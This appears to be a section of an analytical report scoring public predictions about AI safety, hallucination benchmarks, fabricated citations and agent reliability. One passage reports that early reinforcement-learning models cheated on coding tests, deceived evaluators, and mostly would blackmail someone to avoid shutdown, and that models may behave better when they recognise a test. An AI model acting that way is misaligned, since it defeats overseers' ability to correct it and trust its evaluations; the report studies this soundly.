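These exercises hardly covered robustness. Steinhardt's contest included one robustness benchmark, in machine vision, and later questions were overwhelmingly about AI's best performance. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of capability gains often enough to take the pattern seriously, especially in mathematics and coding, but their record on robustness consists of little more than a 3.8-point miss in 2022.

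## Dated predictions that safety problems would be solved

Forecasting contests have paid little attention to robustness, but people who build or criticise AI have often publicly predicted when a safety or reliability problem would be solved, or that it never would be. Most of these predictions come from talks or interviews and include no probability or definition of success. We can still score them by asking whether the speaker described something an outsider could check, and whether it had happened by the date given.

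### Hallucination

In June 2023 Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist in Delhi who uses AI to invent recipes, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about hallucinated ingredients. Altman answered that OpenAI would get the problem to a "much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*). *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman* (Basheer, 2023) reports the same talk more bluntly, with Altman promising a fix that "may take a year or two".

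Whether Altman was right depends on which version of his prediction is scored. Nobody had fixed hallucination by June 2025. Three months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) called it "stubbornly hard to fully solve", so the company was evidently still talking about the problem. But the same article reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, released in August 2025. Someone who considers that "much, much better" could call the milder version correct but about two months late. Altman gave no figure, so the question can't be settled.

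A few days after the talk, Metaculus opened a question with a numerical threshold, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The baseline was GPT-4 at its release, and the deadline was 30 June 2025. The crowd put the chance at 80 per cent when 47 people had made forecasts, but this fell to 10 per cent by the end, and the question resolved as no. The crowd's overall score was −85.7, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores zero and a perfect forecast scores 100. A constant forecast of about 72 per cent would have produced the same score.

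This is one of very few scored forecasts about a reliability problem, and it was much too optimistic. The bar was high, though, since a model that hallucinated a quarter as often as GPT-4 would still have counted as a failure. Metaculus forecasters had also expected too much of AI on the MATH benchmark that June. They may have been too optimistic about AI in general, three months after GPT-4 was released.

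Raza Habib, who co-founded the AI company Humanloop, gave a shorter deadline. Asked in April 2024 how long hallucination would take to solve, he answered "Within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). Habib argued that models are surprisingly well calibrated after their first stage of training and that later training on human preferences spoils this, so developers needed only to preserve that calibration. The deadline passed without a solution, but his explanation has held up better. OpenAI's 2025 article also blames training, along with evaluation, for rewarding models that guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

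Other optimistic statements are harder to use as evidence. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, says that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. If his account is accurate, Hoffman was clearly wrong, but Marcus was the other party to the argument. Mustafa Suleyman predicted in *Agents of action* that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate", which almost any improvement would satisfy.

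The sceptics have a better record, partly because they made safer claims. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable". She accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often, so a large fall in the hallucination rate would not prove her wrong. She also expected the remaining errors to be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. This prediction is more useful because researchers could test it by comparing how often people catch errors from older and newer models.

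At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that hallucinations and unreliability would "continue to haunt" generative AI that year. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. He was right about hallucination, but he would have been right at almost any rate above zero. Neither he nor Bender made the riskier claim that hallucination rates would barely fall. Being right about persistent faults also didn't make Marcus a good guide to capability. His review cites wide agreement that scaling up models had reached diminishing returns, less than a year before METR found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

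Some people still expect a complete fix. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave an 8 per cent chance on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* late in 2025, and a 40 per cent chance on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* in early 2026. The person who set both questions did not define "fixed" and planned to judge the outcome personally, so some traders may have been betting that the judgement would be generous.

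### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI made a much more precise commitment in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a team that would "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". This meant working out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. OpenAI warned that it might not succeed, and said that success would require evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it at a very large scale to solve superintelligence alignment.

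Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave intermediate dates in a podcast interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align the automated researcher and to have mostly built it by mid-2026, ahead of a final deadline of mid-2027. Leike said the project might take longer if AI capability advanced slowly, but the problem would then be less urgent. He also said that if the models were good enough and the team still failed, it would have to tell the public. He told Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the approach was "pretty likely" to work.

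The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. OpenAI had also promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that the team never received anything close to that and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them pointed out that OpenAI had never said how to calculate the share. It could have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

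The deadline is about seven months away, but hardly anyone expects OpenAI to meet it. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, 218 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. The person running Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* resolved it as "no" before its end-of-2026 deadline, using criteria they had described as subjective. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that aligning superintelligence remained an unsolved problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another Anthropic researcher, reaches the same conclusion, though it judges most current models to be pretty well aligned. OpenAI had defined success as convincing people like these two researchers, so their opinions are direct evidence that it has not succeeded.

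OpenAI gave the team neither the computing power nor the four years that the plan called for, so this episode is limited evidence about how difficult alignment is. It is better evidence that a company may abandon a safety plan for reasons that have little to do with the science. An estimate of whether such a plan will meet its dates should allow for both the difficulty of the research and the chance that the company abandons it.

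Research has moved closer to the team's intermediate goal than the team's collapse would suggest. Leike wrote that Claude was producing almost all of his team's research code and could run standard experiments mostly by itself, and that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". But his team had made little progress on hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, despite working on them for much of 2025. A commenter on the essay objected that every part of research requires such judgements, and that if copies of one model did all the work, nobody would be there to catch the mistakes they shared.

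### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to understand what happens inside a model instead of judging it only by its behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said the company aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also made what sounds more like a forecast, saying he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). The two descriptions are not identical, but they are similar enough to suggest that Amodei thought the 2027 goal might slip by several years.

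At the time, Anthropic was a long way from either. Its researchers had identified over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, so they had found perhaps 3 per cent. They had better results in an exercise where one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But finding one planted flaw is much easier than detecting most of a model's unknown problems.

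"By 2027" could mean the start of the year, now less than four weeks away, or the end of it. Amodei did not say which problems count, or how often a method must find them to be reliable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that the field will ever reach this goal. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he criticises the argument, which he used to accept, that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

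### Predictions that came true, and a worry that did not

Some warnings about AI have been accurate. Marcus predicted in December 2022 that people would start to die in cases linked to chatbots, and he counts a death in 2023 as confirmation. He also warned that AI would spread misinformation, and by his own account it did, but with less effect than he had feared.

Leike expected less safety progress in 2025 than occurred, so his experience is a better test of whether safety progress always falls short of predictions. The first models to receive large amounts of reinforcement learning made him nervous enough to write a memo to colleagues at Anthropic. Several of the models cheated on coding tests or deceived people in evaluations, and most would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. He later said the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic's researchers added training examples aimed at this kind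 of behaviour, and its rate in their tests fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

In those tests, one AI system sets up a scenario to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. The results may be too favourable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to recognise tests. The finished model recognised them less often and also behaved better, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

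### The statements side by side

| Who and when | What they said | Due | Result | Did the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2023 | Hallucination "fixed", or in a "much, much better place" | About June 2025 | Improved, not fixed | "Fixed": yes, a miss. "Better": no |
| Hoffman, 2023 (as Marcus recalls) | Hallucination gone | Three months later | Not gone | Yes, a miss, if he said it |
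| Metaculus forecasters, from June 2023 | Probably five times fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 | June 2025 | Did not happen | Yes, a miss |
| Habib, April 2024 | Hallucination solved | April 2025 | Not solved | Yes, a miss |
| Bender, August 2023 | Hallucination cannot be fixed | No date | Holds so far | Only a complete fix would refute it |
| Marcus, start of 2025 | Hallucination will persist | End of 2025 | Persisted | Yes, a hit, but an easy one |
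| OpenAI, July 2023 | Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | Mid-2027 | Team disbanded, problem unsolved | Yes, but not yet due |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | A fifth of its secured computing power for this work | Mid-2027 | Far less by May 2024, according to Kahn's sources | Partly, as there was no yearly schedule |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | Not yet due | Partly, as "reliably" and "most" are vague |
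| Amodei, April 2025 | A dependable "MRI for AI" | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due | Partly, for the same reason |

### Why this record is weaker than the one for capability

The four missed predictions in the table nearly amount to one, because all of them concern hallucination and three had deadlines within a few months of each other. If someone had found a way to eliminate hallucination in 2024, Altman, Habib and the Metaculus crowd would all have been right.

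People are also more likely to remember a bold promise that failed than a modest one that came true. Shane Orlick, then president of the AI writing company Jasper, told O'Brien in 2023 that hallucination might never be perfectly solved but would probably keep getting better. He has been right so far, but almost nobody quotes him. Nobody kept a full record of these predictions as people made them, so we cannot know what share failed.

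We also can't tell from executives' remarks how confident they were. Altman said "I think" and "something like that", which might mean a 60 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. Leike told Wiblin that his team had picked four years as an ambitious deadline it thought it could meet. Managers often set targets they expect to miss about half the time, because a tight deadline makes people work faster. Missing such a target is much weaker evidence of bad judgement than a result outside a forecaster's 90 per cent interval.

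Properly scored safety forecasts would avoid most of these problems, but very few exist. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has published predictions since 2018 and graded them itself a year later. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 69 graded predictions, only four of them labelled "safety". The report correctly predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work openly, and that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to alignment. It wrongly predicted that a major AI company would change how it was governed. Its prediction of an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations after an AI-driven attack received partial credit.

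None of the four predictions concerned whether researchers would solve a technical safety problem. Even the investment forecast's success is debatable, because it relied on Anthropic raising up to $4 billion, and Anthropic also builds and sells some of the most capable models. State of AI Report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial successes with suspicion. Three more safety predictions, about stolen models, self-copying agents and cyberdefence products, are due for grading in 2027. The prediction closest to reliability, labelled "research", is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model.

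The evidence that capability beats expectations comes mostly from forecasters who gave numbers, while the evidence that safety falls short of them comes mostly from executives and founders speaking in public. Executives and founders are often too optimistic about capability as well. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, a prediction that Marcus quoted and later marked as wrong. Altman's promise about hallucination is more comparable to Musk's guess than to the median of a forecasting contest.

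## Hallucination rates across model generations

Researchers measure hallucination in many ways and get very different results, though executives who promised to end it and critics who said that was impossible both tended to treat it as a single problem. During 2026, leading models had reported hallucination rates of about 4 per cent on one well-known benchmark and more than 45 per cent on another. The newest models almost never invent academic references, yet invented references in published papers have become far more common. To judge how much progress this represents, we need to know why models hallucinate and what each rate is a percentage of.

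### Why models hallucinate

In the technical paper behind OpenAI's 2025 article on hallucination, Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue that each of the two main stages of language model training contributes separately to the problem.

During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can learn spelling from patterns, because each word it sees helps with others. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn one only if the date appears in the documents, and it learns the date more reliably if it appears many times. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

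The paper estimates the minimum rate of such errors from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. As an analogy, if 20 of the 100 birds a birdwatcher has seen belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training documents appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every document is accurate.

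A model can avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, and the second stage of training could teach it to do so. But most benchmarks give developers a reason to teach it to guess, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model is 20 per cent sure of a date, guessing earns it 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model that guesses will rank higher. If a wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would earn 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points on average, and the model would do better to abstain.

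If a wrong answer carries a penalty of one point, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90. Kalai and his co-authors want benchmarks to state the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to the task. They examined ten widely used tests and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

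OpenAI's article compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined the remaining 1 per cent. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. The later model made about a third as many errors without answering more questions correctly, but a ranking by accuracy would place it below o4-mini.

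This is good evidence that a developer can cut hallucination quickly by training a model to decline to answer, but weaker evidence that benchmarks are the main reason models guess. Companies also lose customers when their models make things up, and they could accept a slightly lower score in exchange for fewer errors. But users who get "I don't know" half the time may prefer a model that answers more often.

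The mathematical proofs that language models must hallucinate use an unusual definition of the word. *Innovation* (2026) describes the framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Any probability above zero counts, so a model that made one false statement in a trillion would satisfy the definition. The proofs are therefore compatible with hallucination rates far too low for anyone to notice.

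### The reasoning models of 2025

Hallucination seemed to be getting worse in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and published their results on a test about public figures. TechRider's *Halucinațiile AI devin din ce în ce mai grave*, which draws on a report in New Scientist, gives hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini, compared with 16 per cent for o1 from the previous year.

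The accuracy scores in OpenAI's report on the models help explain the rise. The o3 model answered 59 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 47 per cent for o1. If both sets of figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no answer to 37 per cent of them and o3 to just 8 per cent. That would mean o3 guessed much more often than o1, even though it also got more questions right. The smaller o4-mini also guessed more than o1, but it answered only 36 per cent of the questions correctly.

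Other tests gave more mixed results. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise a document, found double-digit rises in the hallucination rates of several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. But Forrest Sheng Bao, a Vectara researcher, said OpenAI's and Google's models had almost the same rates with and without reasoning. Emily Bender objected that a test of summarising does not show how accurate a model is at other tasks, and later results have supported her on that point.

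OpenAI said that reasoning was not inherently to blame and that it was working to lower the hallucination rates. Its next major model, GPT-5, hallucinated less. The setback lasted only a few months at OpenAI, but it shows that more capable models are not automatically more truthful.

### How one rate can be 4 per cent and another 45

In late 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers much as Kalai and his co-authors recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge across many subjects. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and does not change when a model declines to answer. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch, so all the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

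The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. GPT-5, at its "high" reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. Out of every 100 questions, it got 39 right, gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the other 61, or about 49, and mostly declined the remaining 12. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64 per cent, so it gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions.

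This rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, and it can rank models in a surprising order. The table shows three hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, knows half | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2% | 4% |
| Knows nearly everything | 90 | 2 | 8 | 2% | 20% |
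| Guesses, knows half | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% | 80% |

The first two models give wrong answers equally often, but the one that answers more questions correctly has a hallucination rate five times as high. A model that declined every question would have the best possible rate, 0 per cent.

In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a reported hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. If it answered half of all questions correctly, it would answer about 2 per cent of them wrongly, compared with GPT-5's 49 per cent a year earlier. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because GPT-5 was among the most accurate models of 2025 rather than the most cautious. *AA-Omniscience* describes other models of that time, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, that were less accurate but already had low hallucination rates.

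*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, gives a much bleaker impression. It contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each opening question, another model plays the user and asks two follow-ups. The tested model has to support what it writes with sources, and the researchers check each claim. They count a claim as a hallucination if its source does not exist or does not support it.

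The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports the results from February 2026 in detail.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The reported rates for leading models of mid-2026 were still above 45 per cent without web search, less than nine points below GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate. Progress on this benchmark has therefore been much slower than on *AA-Omniscience*.

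The difference in denominators explains part of the contrast. *AA-Omniscience* divides by the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. *HalluHard* measures errors among the claims a model makes. An answer about a medical guideline may contain a dozen claims. If a model is right about 95 per cent of its claims and the errors are independent, all 12 will be right only 54 per cent of the time.

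The questions also differ in difficulty. *HalluHard* draws its questions from specialist subjects in which models tend to go wrong, and it requires a source that supports each statement. A correct statement with the wrong source still counts as a hallucination, so a 45 per cent rate does not mean that 45 per cent of the claims are false. This stricter standard is still the relevant one for a lawyer who has to cite the source in court.

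Conversation makes the task harder still, because the tested model has to build on its own earlier answers, and a mistake in the first reply can reappear in the second and third. A model that could safely have declined a short question may already have committed to an answer earlier in the conversation. This format is closer to how people use chatbots than a list of unrelated questions, although few users would ask for sourced legal detail three times in a row with web search turned off.

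Web search reduces faulty references proportionally more than it reduces unsupported content. On *HalluHard*'s research questions, search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with faulty references from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. A reader who clicks on a link and finds a real paper may stop checking and miss the more common error, which is that the paper doesn't support the claim.

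*HalluWorld* (2026), a third benchmark, ranks models differently again. Testers define an artificial world and check a model's statements about it against known facts. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with extended reasoning, had average hallucination rates of about 17 and 18 per cent. The lowest average was 15.5 per cent, for o3, whose 33 per cent rate had caused concern in 2025. GPT-5.5's rate ranged from 0 to 37.5 per cent across the 12 kinds of task in its average, so that average is a poor guide to how often the model hallucinates in general.

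Comparing generations on the same test is safest. The best results on *AA-Omniscience* have improved greatly, probably because developers can teach a model to decline short questions without teaching it any new facts. Long answers with sources have improved more slowly, and they require the model to either know the facts or read its sources carefully.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

In a broader study, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University checked whether 50 widely cited claims about language models still hold. They reran each original paper's test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to each effect and compared its level at the end of September 2026 with the effect size in the original paper. They called a claim "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect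 remained.

By that standard, 22 claims had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. One of the expired claims came from a 2023 study in which William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference, though some other current models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best models invent references at a rate at or near zero.

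*Nature* covered the retest in November, and UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* repeats its figure of about 16 months for the average lifespan of a fault. This average appears to cover only the 22 expired claims, because Queen and Zou estimate an expiry time only for those. The other 28 had not expired by the end of the study, and some had already lasted longer than 16 months. Leaving them out makes faults look shorter-lived than they are.

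The faults that disappeared also varied widely in how long they lasted. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem. A disproportionate tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Queen and Zou's results complicate the idea that safety always lags behind capability. Five of their nine claims about reasoning (56 per cent) had expired, as had six of their 11 claims (55 per cent) about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The samples are small, but if deception and sycophancy were much more persistent than faults of reasoning, we would expect some sign of it here.

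Other results better fit the idea that reliability and robustness improve more slowly than capability. Models had become less vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and less prone to hallucinate in specialist subjects or invent names of software packages, but none of these problems had disappeared. The three effects that grew stronger were models' preference for their own writing when acting as judges, praise that follows the user's stated preference, and poor generation of random numbers. The first two concern honesty or fairness, and developers have had strong commercial reasons to fix the second, sycophancy, since at least 2025.

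The retest probably overstates the improvement somewhat. Developers read well-known papers about their models' failures, and the original prompts may have entered the training data. A model can learn to count the letters in "strawberry" without learning to count the letters in other words. Researchers also tend to publish striking effects, which often shrink in replications even when the thing being studied hasn't changed. Testing new examples of each fault would distinguish real improvement from familiarity with the test.

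Turner points out the opposite bias, which makes models look worse. Academic publishing is so slow that papers often describe models their readers no longer use. He cites a study of university assessments, published in April 2026, that drew general conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Another recent test, by the US research organisation Just Facts, found many more invented sources than Queen and Zou did. It put 100 politically charged questions to the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, the four chatbots cited 419 sources, of which 104 were web pages that did not exist and 77 did not support the claims they were cited for. Only 46 per cent of the sources were sound. The answers were much better, with 73 to 94 per cent correct depending on the chatbot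 and the political slant of the question.

The two studies used different kinds of source, which may account for much of the disagreement. A scholarly paper has a fixed title that many documents repeat, while a web address is an arbitrary string that may appear only once, the sort of fact that a model will get wrong according to Kalai's argument. Websites also move or delete pages, so some of the 104 may have existed when the models were trained. Even so, a quarter of all sources is far too many to claim that current chatbots in general have stopped making sources up.

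### Why incidents can rise while rates fall

Invented references have spread through the scientific literature. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, led an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. His team searched four databases for the title of each cited work and treated a reference as fabricated if none contained it. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the team found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references. The rate was about four fabrications per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

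A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including preprints, which researchers post online before journal review. Yin estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated, and calls this estimate conservative. It is about 36 times the number Topaz's team found over more than three years. The audits cover different collections and use different methods, so neither total is certain, but both found a sharp rise after language models came into wide use.

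In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained about 120 cases by May 2025 and nearly 500 by late October. The true number of cases is higher because many fabrications go unnoticed. Some of the increase probably reflects better detection, since judges and opposing lawyers have become more suspicious.

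The number of invented references that reach print depends on how many references people ask for, how often the model invents one, and how often someone catches it. In a hypothetical example, researchers ask chatbots for 10,000 references in one year. The model invents 55 per cent of them, and researchers who are used to its mistakes catch 98 per cent of the inventions, so 110 reach print. Three years later, they ask for a million references. The model invents only 2 per cent, but researchers have come to trust it and catch only 80 per cent of the inventions, so 4,000 reach print. The number of invented references in print has risen more than 35-fold even though the model's error rate has fallen by a factor of more than 27.

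Those numbers are made up, but Topaz has seen checking fail in his own work. He told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish a paper had inserted a fake citation. The citation got past several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Topaz has studied AI for 15 years, so expertise is evidently not enough protection.

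Many people also use older or cheaper models, which Topaz thinks partly explains the rise, according to UA.News. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors wrote most of the papers from early 2026 during 2025. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about the models that did best in the Stanford retest. If those models have almost stopped inventing references, the rate per 10,000 papers should begin to fall during 2027 as authors switch to them. A continued rise would suggest that the laboratory results do not hold in ordinary use, or that too many people are still using old models.

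Chatbots make different errors on everyday factual questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive political topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

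TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and gives examples of their mistakes. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) but answered 2022 on others.

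One of Gemini's errors would have passed a check for invented sources. Asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, it took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The figures were real and the method was sensible, but the total included arrivals on 1 August itself, so the answer was wrong.

We cannot tell from Full Fact's test whether such errors are becoming rarer, because there are no earlier results for comparison, and 22 questions about British life are not a representative sample of what people ask. In a separate trial that began in February, the charity asked chatbots about false claims its reporters were about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. We cannot calculate an error rate from that count without knowing how many questions were asked.

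Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, thinks the main problem is that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether the information was right, out of date or about something that had not happened yet. Models that have learned to decline obscure questions on a benchmark may still fail to detect that a familiar fact has changed, because nothing about the old answer seems uncertain. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. If it keeps the same questions and updates the correct answers, it can measure whether newer models get better at detecting such changes.

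## How consistently AI agents repeat their successes

When Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day, several answered correctly on some days and incorrectly on others. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can be just as inconsistent. Their mistakes are also harder to undo than a chatbot's wrong answer, because an agent may have already taken an action such as paying out a refund.

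Researchers summarise an agent's results over repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of processing a refund correctly, and its attempts are independent. Over five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999 per cent, while pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Pass@5 is the more useful measure for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep one that works, while pass^5 is more useful for a shop that gets the same request from five customers.

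Real attempts are seldom independent, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent always succeeded on nine kinds of refund and always failed on a tenth, the share of tasks it completed at least once and the share it completed every time would both average 90 per cent, however often it tried. METR's results for GPT-5 fall between this case and full independence. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it succeeded at least once on about two-thirds. If each attempt had independently had a 50 per cent chance of success, then over six attempts it would have succeeded at least once on 98 per cent of tasks and every time on 2 per cent.

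### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran a much broader test based on repeated attempts. The final version of their study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

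Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, checked the record for rule violations and rated how serious they were.

The team used these runs to calculate twelve metrics in four groups, with each metric scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The last two columns of the table average scores from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online table of results. One column covers the four least accurate agents, which average 29 per cent accuracy, and the other covers the four most accurate, which average 78 per cent.

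| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Least accurate four | Most accurate four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether attempts at a task all succeed or all fail | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether attempts take those actions in the same order | 0.70 | 0.72 |
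| Consistency | Resources | Whether attempts use similar amounts of time and money | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy that survives tool failures | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Robustness | Environment | Share of accuracy that survives changes of format | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Robustness | Wording | Share of accuracy that survives rewording | 0.86 | 0.87 |
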